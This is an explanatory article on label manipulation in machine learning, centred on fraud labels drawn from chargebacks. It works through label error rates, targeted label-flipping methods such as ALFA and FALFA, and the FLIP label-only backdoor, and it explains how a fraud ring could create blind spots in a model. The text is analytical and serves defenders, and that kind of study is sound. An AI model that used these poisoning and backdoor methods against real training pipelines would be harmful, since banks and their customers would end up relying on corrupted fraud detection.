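# Label manipulation in machine learning, with fraud labels drawn from chargebacks and investigations

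## Labels, label errors and label manipulation

Label manipulation means deliberately causing false labels to enter a machine learning model's training data. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" on an e-mail, "cat" on a photograph or "fraud" on a card payment. A model trained on labelled examples learns the right answers only from the labels, so a person who can change enough of them can change the model without touching its code. Fraud is hard to label because the record of a payment seldom shows whether a thief made it. Banks infer most labels from later events, which cardholders, merchants and fraudsters all influence.

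In supervised learning, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it, a training algorithm takes in labelled data and adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Once deployed, the model makes predictions for new cases that have no label yet. Six invented payments show what such data look like.

| Payment | Amount | Shop | Shop in cardholder's country? | Time | Label |
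|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12 | Grocer | Yes | 18:05 | Legitimate |
| 2 | €840 | Electronics | No | 03:12 | Fraud |
| 3 | €65 | Clothing | Yes | 12:40 | Legitimate |
| 4 | €59 | Online game | Yes | 21:30 | Fraud |
| 5 | €790 | Electronics | No | 02:47 | Fraud |
| 6 | €35 | Restaurant | No | 20:15 | Legitimate |

The columns between the payment number and the label are features, the facts available when the payment is made. Training searches for a rule that turns features into a score, high for the rows marked "fraud" and low for the others. Payments 2 and 5 suggest an obvious rule, which is to give high scores to expensive electronics bought abroad at night. Payment 4 looks like an ordinary evening purchase, but its label is "fraud", so training will raise the scores of similar purchases without checking whether anyone stole the card.

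### Where labels come from

The most familiar source of labels is annotators, who look at an example and write down the answer. This works when the example contains the answer, as a photograph of a dog does.

Other labels come from later outcomes. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), a payment is usually labelled as fraud after a request for a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it with the bank that issued the card). The request tends to come nearly a month after the payment. Cardholders don't notice some frauds, and some requests concern bad goods rather than fraud. Payments that draw no chargeback count as legitimate by default, as Gaurav Dhama, a researcher at the card network Mastercard, points out in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (2026). Since nearly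 all payments draw no chargeback, nearly all the labels in such a training set are assigned by default.

User reports, such as a click on "this is spam" or a call to the bank, are a third source of labels. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, warn that outsiders can send corrupted samples directly to a spam filter or a database of user profiles. Reports and outcomes overlap, because a chargeback also begins with somebody's report. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment risk models, uses one label for both fraud reported by banks and fraud chargebacks.

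The last source of labels is another model. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the data work of a simulated business, includes a task about couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled a courier as a thief if the company's automated risk engine had deactivated the account or a review desk had confirmed a theft. Its models reached an AUC of 0.932 on later data. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) But that figure measures agreement with the engine and the desk, whose history *Argo-Bench* calls "reliable in one direction only". The agent's prompt had recommended those labels, and the agent described them as proxies in its note.

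### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A false fraud label is a legitimate transaction recorded as fraud, and ε01 stands for the rate of such labels among legitimate transactions. A missed fraud label is a fraudulent transaction recorded as legitimate, and ε10 stands for their rate among frauds. In each symbol the first digit gives the truth and the second gives the record, with 1 for fraud. Take 10,000 invented payments, 200 of them fraudulent:

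| | Recorded as fraud | Recorded as legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly fraud | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Truly legitimate | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| Total | 199 | 9,801 | 10,000 |

Here ε10 is 50/200, or 25%, and ε01 is 49/9,800, or 0.5%. The second rate looks negligible until one reads down the "fraud" column, where 49 of the 199 entries, about a quarter, are false. Legitimate payments are so numerous that a tiny error rate among them produces about as many false entries as a large error rate among frauds. If π is the true share of fraud, the false share of recorded frauds is

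ε01(1 − π) / [ε01(1 − π) + (1 − ε10)π].

With the same two error rates and fraud ten times rarer, at 0.2% of payments, that share rises to about 77%.

The bank sees only the bottom row of the table. Its count of 199 frauds is almost exactly right because the two kinds of error happen to cancel, so a plausible total is not evidence that the individual labels are correct.

In some settings one of the two rates is close to zero. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assumes that fraud confirmed by an audit is real, so ε01 is zero. In its model, an unconfirmed case may never have been audited, or the audit may have missed the fraud. For card payments, ε01 cannot be set to zero, because people dispute payments that they made themselves.

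A single pair of rates is also an average that treats errors as depending only on whether the case is fraud, whereas *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) argues that hidden fraud depends on the individual case and on the cases connected to it. An ε10 of 25% could mean that every fraud has a one-in-four chance of being missed, or that one kind of fraud is missed every time. A model can learn something about each kind of fraud in the first situation, but in the second it learns to treat the missed kind as legitimate.

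### Precision, recall and the decision threshold

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Suppose a model learned to reproduce the recorded labels in the table exactly. It would flag 199 payments, 150 of them real frauds, for a precision of 150/199 (75.4%) and a recall of 150/200 (75%). Measured against the recorded labels, however, it would score 100% on both. A perfect detector that flagged exactly the 200 true frauds would score lower on the same evaluation, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 75.4%, because the evaluation treats the incorrect labels as correct.

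Most models produce a score, and the bank chooses a decision threshold above which it declines the payment or sends it for review. If a model flags 120 of the 10,000 payments at a threshold of 0.9, and 108 of them are frauds, its precision is 90% and its recall is 54%. If it flags 400 at a threshold of 0.5, including 170 frauds, recall rises to 85% and precision falls to 42.5%. The best threshold depends on how much a missed fraud costs the bank compared with declining or reviewing a legitimate payment. Since banks use labelled cases to set the threshold, false labels can also move it without changing any scores.

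### Error, lie or attack

Payment 4, the online game, could have got its "fraud" label in several ways, including through an honest mistake. The cardholder may have forgotten the purchase, not recognised the name on the statement, or, in an example from Mastercard, not known that a child had used the card. Bank staff also make mistakes, such as coding a real fraud as a generic chargeback.

Labels can be wrong without anyone lying or mistyping anything. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) describes a marketplace whose warning system flagged a business customer as shrinking when its spending was at an all-time high. The label compared spending in the months before and after a given date, so a seasonal dip counted as decline. About one in three flags disappeared once the comparison allowed for the season. In a test that varied only the strength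 of the seasonal swing, the rate of false decline rose from below 0.01% to 27.3%.

Another possibility is strategic reporting. The cardholder bought the game, regrets it, and claims fraud to get the €59 back. Dishonestly disputing a legitimate payment in this way is called first-party misuse, or friendly fraud. Dhama calls the resulting label "a strategic lie" and models ε01 as the outcome of a strategic game between cardholder and bank, in which false disputes increase with the amount at stake and decrease as disputing takes more work or detection becomes more likely. The harm to the fraud model is a side effect, and the cardholder may not know the model exists.

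Someone may also corrupt training data deliberately to change the model, which is called data poisoning. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning that changes the labels of chosen examples but leaves the examples untouched. A fraud ring without access to the bank's database could try to get the same result by making purchases and disputing them. The term *label manipulation* plainly covers the ring. A customer who falsely disputes a charge to get a refund is a borderline case, because the lie is deliberate but the damage to the training data is incidental. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which people misreport data because they want the learner to reach a conclusion that suits them. It separates this from poisoning, where the aim is to degrade the model.

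Disputes with different motives can leave identical rows in the data, because the record contains a payment, a dispute and perhaps a reason code, but no field for motive. Mastercard acknowledges that disputes of payments the customer authorised closely resemble true fraud in dispute systems, and that merchants and issuing banks often lack the shared data to tell them apart. Training treats identical rows the same way, so the motive does not affect the model's accuracy, but it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy. Clearer merchant names on statements help forgetful customers recognise their payments but do not stop a fraud ring, which will also change its methods once the bank responds.

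Patterns across many records sometimes reveal motive. According to Dhama's account, lies should cluster where amounts are high and disputing is easy. But the seasonal labels also clustered, by month, without any dishonesty, so a cluster is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent.

### What an attacker may want

The simplest goal of label manipulation is to degrade the model generally, by introducing enough false labels that it makes errors on all kinds of transactions. NIST classifies this as an attack on availability, because a fraud system that declines good customers at random is barely usable. A saboteur might want this result, and so might a thief who expects the bank to respond to complaints by raising its threshold for declining transactions.

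Most thieves would gain more from a blind spot, where the model works normally except on chosen cases. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an attacker who inverts the default labels on particular historical profiles, so that a lender's credit-scoring model learns to approve high-risk loans. Overall accuracy may hardly change, so checking it alone is poor protection against this attack.

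A backdoor is an even more precise attack, in which the model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over data both in training and at the time of use. This is difficult in many fields but less so in payments, where the same person can make purchases before and after the model is trained. A trigger might be an unusual combination of amount, shop type and hour.

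Changing labels alone can install a backdoor, although *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), like much of the literature, associates label flipping with general degradation and backdoors with targeted behaviour. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examine one such attack, called FLIP. It changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in a standard collection of small photographs and alters no training image. The trained model then puts 99.7% of the attacker's chosen images in the wrong class when they carry the trigger. This result comes from photographs rather than fraud data, and the attacker could choose exactly which labels to change, which a cardholder filing disputes cannot do.

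### The retraining loop

A bank's current fraud model helps determine the labels used to train the next one. When the model declines a payment, no one finds out whether that payment was fraudulent. When it approves one, the cardholder may dispute it, and if they don't, the payment is labelled "legitimate" by default. Labels from investigations are limited in a similar way, because staff mostly open cases that a model or rule has flagged. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through or sent for investigation.

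*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Of 10,000 true frauds, the bank declines 4,000 and permanently loses their labels. Of the 6,000 it approves, 2,000 are never reported and another 1,500 are reported too late for training. That leaves 2,500 labels, about 200 of them wrong. The measured error rate depends heavily on how the bank treats frauds with no report by training time. Dhama counts these 3,500 as missing labels and uses ε10 only for labels that arrived and were false. If a bank instead labels them legitimate, its ε10 among approved frauds is at least 58%.

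The feedback loop can correct missed fraud labels more easily than false fraud labels. If missed labels lead the model to approve a certain kind of theft, the victims may still complain, and correct labels arrive gradually over the following months. But when the model learns from false fraud labels to decline a certain kind of honest customer, the bank gets no evidence that the blocked payments were legitimate. The error can then persist for as long as the bank learns only from approved payments, unless it lets some suspect payments through to see what happens.

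Repeated retraining also helps a patient attacker. Zeng and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which an attacker added a few malicious examples at every round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% at the fifth round, 0.73% at the tenth and 30% at the fifteenth. The data were synthetic two-dimensional points, so the figures are of little use for predicting error rates at a bank, but they suggest that several rounds with low error rates are weak evidence of safety.

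### Early history

The first poisoning attacks came from computer security. NIST dates them to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio and colleagues, 2011) studied a then-leading type of classifier, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. It showed that an adversary who controlled some of the training data could subvert the learning process, and it proposed a simple mathematical correction. *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for the most harmful data, to raise the classifier's test error significantly. By 2020, a survey by Goldblum and colleagues catalogued targeted, untargeted and backdoor attacks on both neural networks and older models. Label-only backdoors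 such as FLIP came later, and in 2026 researchers were still working out how to audit for them.

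## What false labels teach a model

A fraud model learns how often payments of a given kind carry the label "fraud", which can differ from how often they are fraudulent. Write f(x) for the true fraud rate among payments with features x, and g(x) for the share of those payments labelled "fraud". A "fraud" label can arise in two ways. Either the payment was fraudulent, with probability f(x), and the record is right, with probability 1 − ε10. Or the payment was legitimate, with probability 1 − f(x), and the record is wrong, with probability ε01. Adding the two gives

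g(x) = (1 − ε10) f(x) + ε01 (1 − f(x)) = ε01 + (1 − ε10 − ε01) f(x).

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same expression, assuming that the error rates depend only on whether the case is truly positive. If confirmed fraud is always real, ε01 is zero and the expression becomes (1 − ε10) f(x), the form in *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks*. Standard training moves a model's score towards g(x), because no other score fits the recorded labels better on average.

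### Constant error rates rescale the scores

With the error rates used earlier, an ε10 of 25% and an ε01 of 0.5%, the formula becomes g(x) = 0.005 + 0.745 f(x).

| True fraud rate f(x) | Observed rate g(x) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 37.8% |
| 90% | 67.6% |
| 100% | 75.0% |

Even a payment that is certain to be fraudulent gets a score of only 75%. If a bank declines payments scoring above 50% in order to stop those more likely fraudulent than not, it will decline only those with a true fraud probability above 66%.

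The order of the scores stays the same, however, as long as ε10 and ε01 add up to less than 1. The formula is then a straight line with a positive slope, so a payment with a higher true rate also has a higher observed rate. If the two add up to exactly 1, every payment has the same observed rate and the labels contain no information about fraud. If they add up to more than 1, the order reverses.

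AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it remains a fair way to compare models when error rates are constant. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) simulated 100 scoring functions of varying quality and evaluated them on clean labels and on labels that were wrong 10% of the time. AUC put the functions in the same order both times. Mean average precision, another measure of ranking quality, almost preserved the order.

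The value of the AUC does change. If a is the false share of recorded frauds and b is the share of frauds hidden among payments recorded as legitimate, then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(true AUC − 0.5).

In the earlier table of 10,000 payments, a was 24.6% and b was 0.5%, so a model with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of only 0.84. A bank could conclude that the model is weak when the gap comes from errors in the labels.

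Constant errors also make learning slower. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that optimising AUC on noisy labels is still consistent with optimising it on clean ones, but that the noise can affect a model trained on finite data. With the error rates above, two segments of payments with true fraud rates of 2% and 1% appear to have rates of 1.99% and 1.25%, so a bank needs about twice as many payments to tell them apart with the same statistical confidence.

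### Errors in one segment can reverse the order

The reassuring result about order depends on the same error rates applying everywhere. Suppose instead that 70% of the frauds in the riskier segment carry the label "legitimate", while the labels in the safer segment are all correct. With 10,000 payments in each segment, the bank would have these data:

| Segment | True frauds | Recorded frauds | True rate | Observed rate |
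|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 2% | 0.6% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 1% | 1.0% |

Segment A is twice as risky as segment B but looks safer in the labels. A model trained on these labels will give A's payments lower scores than B's, and more data will only reinforce the wrong ranking.

The reversal begins when 101 of A's frauds, just over half, are missing from the record. False fraud labels can also cause it. If A's labels were correct, 101 false disputes among B's 9,900 legitimate payments would make B look riskier than A. An attacker who wants to protect thefts in one segment can therefore suppress reports there or generate false ones elsewhere.

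Correcting the observed rates with one average error rate makes the total right but leaves the segments in the wrong order. Across both segments, 140 of 300 frauds are missing, an average ε10 of 46.7%. Dividing the observed rates by the remaining 53.3% gives 1.1% for A and 1.9% for B. To correct the order, the bank would have to know the error rate in each segment.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order of the true rates can survive errors that vary from case to case, if the error rates are related to the true rate in certain ways. Honest mistakes might meet this condition if investigators err mostly on ambiguous cases. A fraud ring's false labels seem unlikely to meet it, because they would cluster around whichever merchants or kinds of purchase the ring wants to exploit.

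### Rare fraud magnifies random errors

Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments, of which 200 (0.2%) are fraudulent, and someone flips 1% of all labels at random. This relabels about 2 frauds as legitimate and 998 legitimate payments as fraud. The training set now contains 1,196 payments labeled as fraud, but only 198 of those labels are correct, so there are about five false fraud labels for each true one.

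The same attack would do little damage to a balanced dataset. With 50,000 examples in each class, flipping 1% of the labels at random would leave each class with one false label for every 99 correct ones. It is therefore hard to judge the effect of a 1% flip rate without knowing the class balance.

Both error rates here are 1%, so the observed rate is 0.01 + 0.98 f(x). A segment with no fraud has an observed rate of 1%, an average segment 1.2%, and a segment with ten times the average fraud rate 3.0%. The segments stay in the right order, but a tenfold difference in risk shows up as a difference of about two and a half times.

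Models also differ in how closely they fit individual false labels. Gradient-boosted trees, which are common for tabular data, add small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. If the current model gives an ordinary purchase a 1% chance of fraud, a correct "legitimate" label leaves an error of 0.01 and a false "fraud" label leaves an error of 0.99. The false label therefore has about as much influence on the next tree as 99 correct ones. *ITBoost* (2026) describes this family of methods as fundamentally susceptible to label noise and lists variants that limit the influence of large errors.

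### How an attacker chooses which labels to flip

An attacker who flips labels at random wastes much of the effort, because many of the flips land on examples that barely influence the model. Flipping the clearest cases is a simple improvement. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) simulates such an adversary by training a reference model on clean labels and then flipping the labels of the examples that the model classifies by the widest margin.

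A more systematic attacker treats the choice as an optimisation problem and looks for the set of at most B flips that produces the worst model after training. Solving this exactly is impractical because the attacker would need to retrain the model for every candidate set and does not have the future data on which the model will make its errors.

The Adversarial Label Flip Attack (ALFA) was an early shortcut. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) explains that ALFA computes two losses for each example, one with its label kept and one with its label flipped. ALFA then lets each flip take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This turns an intractable search into a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly.

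Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, adapted the idea to neural networks and called the result FALFA. Their attacker knows the training data and the type of model, and can change only labels. Let f be the model trained on clean labels, f′ the model trained on altered labels y′, and X the features. FALFA looks for the labels that minimise

loss(f′(X), y′) − loss(f(X), y′), with at most B labels changed.

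In words, it looks for labels that the poisoned model fits well and the clean model fits badly. The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. When both models are held fixed, the objective is linear in the labels. Changing a label from "legitimate" to "fraud" changes it by

log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p′ / (1 − p′)],

where p is the clean model's fraud probability for that example and p′ is the poisoned model's. Suppose the clean model gives two legitimate payments a 2% chance of fraud, while the poisoned model gives one of them 10% and the other 3%. Flipping the first lowers the objective by 1.69, and flipping the second lowers it by 0.42. An attacker with one flip left would choose the first, because the poisoned model has already moved further towards calling it fraud.

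The limit on flips counts changed labels using absolute values, |y′ − y|, which are not linear. Chang and colleagues replace these with λ(y′ − y), where λ is 1 if the original label y was 0 and −1 if it was 1. (Their pseudocode reverses these signs.) Since every flip counts equally toward the limit, solving the linear programme amounts to flipping the B labels that lower the objective most. FALFA starts from random flips, trains f′, solves the linear programme, retrains on the new labels, and repeats until the labels stop changing. This took two rounds on average. On the slowest dataset, FALFA took 22 seconds, compared with 406 for ALFA.

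The experiments used ten public tabular datasets, each split into 80% for training and 20% for testing, with five repetitions. Flipping 10% of training labels at random reduced test accuracy by an average of 0.98 percentage points. When FALFA chose the same number of labels to flip, the average loss was about 7.6 points, ranging from 2.3 on a dataset that was hard to classify even with clean labels to 11.6 on an easier one. But the positive class was not rare in any of these datasets, making up 44% to 77% of examples.

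Chosen flips have not been so powerful in every test. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested a version of ALFA on the Enron e-mail dataset against a defence that removed outliers. Adding mislabelled examples equal to 3% of the data raised test error by only 2%. The paper concluded that an attacker who changes only the labels has little power compared with one who also changes the features. This matters for payments because a ring that makes purchases and then disputes them chooses the amount, shop and time along with the label.

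An attacker does not always need to know the model in detail. Goldblum and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which a gradient-based search for label flips succeeded against several linear models that the attacker could not inspect. By contrast, *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an attacker who uses the model's gradients to select flips, and proves that the selection is optimal for the attacker's objective at each training step. An outsider filing disputes would not have those gradients.

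Attackers can also aim to cause financial losses rather than lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 attack on models that predict financial prices. The attacker calculated how profitable each training example would have been as a trade, then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable 10%. Trading losses rose by more than 130%. Someone attacking a fraud model could similarly choose which labels to change by the money at stake, which could do a lot of financial damage with little effect on the number of errors.

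### Experiments on fraud data

The same survey reports a fraud detection experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels in an insurance dataset cut recall from 88% to 47%. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment, described in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, by training a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on clean and poisoned versions of 1,000,000 insurance records.

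| Measure | Clean labels | Poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Precision | 79% | 38% |
| Recall | 88% | 47% |
| Legitimate claims wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The survey quotes the recall correctly, but the numbers in the right-hand column cannot all be true of the same test. If the model wrongly flagged 2.8% of legitimate claims and missed 53% of frauds, its accuracy could be 74.5% only if about 45% of claims were fraudulent, and its precision would then be about 93%, not 38%. The precision, recall and false-alarm rate together imply an accuracy of about 95%.

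The size of the attack is also unclear. Kure and colleagues write in one place that they flipped 5% of "fraud and non-fraud labels" and in another that they flipped 5% of fraud labels. If 3% of the records were fraudulent, the first description would mean 50,000 flips and the second 1,500. In the larger attack, false fraud labels would outnumber the real ones.

The observed-rate formula also does not predict such a large drop. With both error rates at 5%, a claim whose true fraud probability is above 50% still has an observed rate above 50%. If only fraud labels are flipped, the cut-off rises slightly, to 52.6%. A large loss of recall would have to come from the forest fitting individual false labels, which is possible, but the reported results do not show that it happened. The experiment is weak evidence that flips can hurt a fraud model, and the drop from 88% to 47% should not be used to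 estimate the effect of 5% false labels.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks on Credit Card Fraud* (2025), Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues poisoned 5% of the fraudulent and 15% of the legitimate training data, drawn from card transactions made in September 2013. They tested a random forest and two boosting methods, AdaBoost and XGBoost, and measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare classes better than accuracy does. "Strategic" label flips did more damage than random flips or a backdoor. The worst result was an AUPRC of 0.62, for AdaBoost under strategic flips.

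That ranking agrees with the FALFA results, but the attack was enormous by a real bank's standards. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, flipping 15% of legitimate payments would create about 75 false frauds for each real one. The researchers also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. If false fraud labels are present before this step, SMOTE will generate more examples from them. The experiment supports the claim that the choice of labels matters, but it doesn't measure the harm that a few hundred false disputes would cause.

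### Which models withstand random flips

Tests of tree-based models on other kinds of data have had mixed results. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a gradient boosting machine was highly accurate and resisted flipped labels well, about as well as a neural network. The random forest it tested was very accurate at first but lost accuracy almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were flipped.

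The random forest in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* was much more robust. On images of handwritten digits with up to 20% of labels flipped, it never lost more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, while logistic regression, a simple linear model, lost 7.05. Random forests were therefore robust in one experiment but not in another, so the data and settings evidently matter as much as the type of model.

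Newer models for tabular data may handle false labels better. *TabICLv2* (2026) introduces a foundation model, meaning one trained in advance on many datasets and then applied to new ones. The study replaced up to half of the training labels in six two-class datasets with random ones. TabICLv2 and a similar model tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods. Some of the random labels were correct by chance, so fewer labels were false than were replaced. The study also chose datasets that had little noise and on which models could already reach a high AUC. Because it picked the labels to replace at random, it leaves open how these models would cope with an attacker who picks labels carefully.

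### FLIP, a backdoor made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack mentioned earlier. FLIP works in three steps.

The attacker first builds an ordinary backdoored model, called an expert. For example, to make the expert classify trucks with the trigger as deer, the attacker stamps the trigger on copies of truck images, labels the copies "deer", adds them to the training data, and trains a model on the result. The attacker saves the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at many points during training. The victim never sees the expert or its altered images.

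In the next stage, trajectory matching, the attacker searches for labels that make training on clean images follow the same path as the expert's training. From a saved set of parameters, the attacker takes two separate training steps, one on the expert's data, which includes images with the trigger, and one on clean images alone, with adjustable "soft" labels. Soft labels spread probability over several classes (say, 70% truck and 30% deer). The attacker measures the distance between the two resulting sets of parameters, adjusts the soft labels to reduce it, and repeats from other saved points. If the steps matched perfectly throughout, the victim's model would end up identical to the expert, including its backdoor.

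Finally, the attacker rounds the soft labels to ordinary ones. For each image, the attacker subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes. The images with the largest differences are given that wrong class as their label, up to the attacker's limit on flips. The rest keep their correct labels.

The flipped labels work because training on certain mislabelled clean images changes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on images with the trigger would. Jha and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, flipping the labels of the images most similar to the trigger, but it was much weaker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FLIP flipped 1,000 of 50,000 training labels and succeeded on 99.4% of test images with the trigger. Accuracy on normal images fell by 1.8 percentage points. The attack also worked when the attacker did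 not know the victim's exact model or training data.

The 99.7% success rate mentioned earlier comes from the 2026 reproduction by Dey and Islam, with 1,500 labels flipped, or 3% of the total. It is an average over three training runs in which the attack was meant to make the model classify truck images with the trigger as deer. A model trained on clean labels made that mistake on 0.1% of those images. Accuracy on normal images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. Of the flipped labels, 1,297 were on trucks, although the method did not require the flips to concentrate there.

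This trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. A second trigger, a small patch of high-contrast pixels, succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original study. Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner, while the original study put patches in all four, but the gap still suggests that success can depend heavily on details of the trigger. Audits that compare labels with features learned elsewhere can remove much of the attack, though about a quarter of it remains on some pairs of classes.

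### Why overall accuracy is a poor alarm

When 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate. If label manipulation makes an otherwise perfect model miss half of all frauds, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which a bank could easily mistake for normal variation. The fall would be even smaller if the model missed only frauds at one merchant or with a rare combination of features.

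Errors in the test labels also lower a perfect detector's score, as in the earlier table, and the effect is worse when fraud is rare. In the example of 100,000 payments with 1% of labels flipped, a perfect detector would disagree with 1,000 labels and score 99.0% accuracy. A model that never flagged fraud would score 98.8%. The perfect detector's measured recall would be only 16.6%, because 998 of the 1,196 payments labelled as fraud are legitimate and it correctly does not flag them.

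Other labels derived from later events raise the same problem. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict which apps Google will remove from its store. It concludes that its label noise was too small to damage the model badly, so imperfect outcome labels do not always cause serious harm. But a bank cannot confirm that its own label errors are harmless by testing a model against the same labels.

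Training accuracy can be misleading when labels have been manipulated. When Chang and colleagues flipped labels at random, training and test accuracy fell at similar rates, so the problem was visible in the training data. Under the FALFA attack, the model fitted the poisoned labels well while its accuracy on clean test data declined. On the hardest dataset, training accuracy even rose as more labels were flipped. This happens because FALFA's objective favors labels that the poisoned model can fit easily. A bank therefore needs to measure recall and false alarms, by segment, on cases whose labels it has verified independently.

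### What image experiments leave open about payments

FLIP's near-perfect success rate does not carry over directly to fraud detection. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, so an attacker has thousands of truck labels to flip. The 2026 reproduction flipped 1,297 of them, about 26% of the class. A set of 50,000 payments with a fraud rate of 0.2% contains only 100 frauds, so at most 100 labels could change from "fraud" to "legitimate". Flipping 1,500 labels from "legitimate" to "fraud" would multiply the recorded number of frauds by 16, which a bank would probably notice.

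FLIP follows a neural network's parameters through many small training steps, but gradient-boosted trees grow by adding new branches and have no fixed set of parameters to follow, so the attack would need a different method. Payment data also change over time, and a trigger chosen today must still work after the bank retrains.

Some differences favour an attacker who targets payments. Cardholders cannot pick labels from the whole training set, but they can add examples to it by making purchases, which FLIP's attacker cannot do. False labels may also be harder to notice in payments. Anyone can see that a photograph labelled "deer" shows a truck, but Chang and colleagues note that finding the true label in tabular data takes expertise.

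## Tracing a fraud label to the events behind it

Whether a fraud label is true depends on what the bank wants it to record. Suppose a cardholder buys the €59 online game from the earlier table, plays it, and then tells the bank that a stranger made the purchase. The label "fraud" is false if the bank wants to find stolen cards, because the cardholder made the payment, but true if it wants to find payments in which somebody cheated the merchant. The bank therefore has to choose the model's target, which is what the model should predict, before it can count label errors.

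### Choosing the target

A bank could use its fraud label to mark third-party fraud (someone uses a card without the cardholder's permission), abuse (anyone involved in the payment acts dishonestly) or chargeback loss (a chargeback takes the money back from the merchant). In ordinary cases, the same payment can be labeled differently depending on which of these the bank chooses.

| What happened | Third-party fraud? | Abuse? | Chargeback loss? |
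|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card and the cardholder disputes the payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief uses a stolen card and nobody notices | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cardholder dishonestly disputes a purchase | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cardholder forgets a purchase and disputes it | No | No | Yes |
| Goods never arrive and the cardholder disputes the payment | No | Only if the merchant meant to cheat | Yes |

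In an invented set of 100 fraud chargebacks, 70 follow thefts, 20 are dishonest disputes and 10 are honest mistakes. If the target is third-party fraud, 30 of the fraud labels are false, compared with 10 if the target is any abuse, whether by thieves or customers, and none if it is chargeback loss. Chargeback loss is a convenient target because its labels come straight from the accounting records, but a model trained on it will ignore thefts that nobody reports and may turn away customers who tend to complain.

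The choice should depend on what the bank will do with the score. Asking for a one-time code may stop a thief who has only the card number, but a cardholder who plans to dispute the payment can enter the code.

Published figures do not always separate these cases. Mastercard (2025) uses "friendly fraud" for genuine payments that cardholders challenge "mistakenly or intentionally", so a figure based on that definition would overstate dishonesty. Dhama's two papers also differ. In his paper on label recovery, Dhama targets third-party fraud and leaves first-party misuse for later work. In his paper on fraud types, he counts friendly fraud as fraud, which implies that the true label is "fraud", but he also calls the resulting chargeback a false positive, which implies that it is "legitimate". Either view is reasonable, but the same target cannot use both.

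### From authorisation to the fraud report

A typical card payment involves the cardholder's bank, called the issuer, and the merchant's bank, called the acquirer. A fraud label can change at several points as the two banks handle the payment.

| Step | Who acts | What the record gains | Label at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Issuer | An approval or a decline | None if declined, "legitimate" by default if approved |
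| Notice | Cardholder or bank staff | Nothing until someone reports a problem | Still "legitimate" |
| Dispute | Cardholder, then issuer | A chargeback with a reason code | "Fraud" if the code is a fraud code |
| Fraud report | Issuer | A report to the card network | "Fraud", with or without a chargeback |
| Contest | Merchant, through the acquirer | Evidence against the dispute | Still "fraud" |
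| Ruling | Issuer or card network | A win or loss for the merchant | Depends on whether the bank updates the label |

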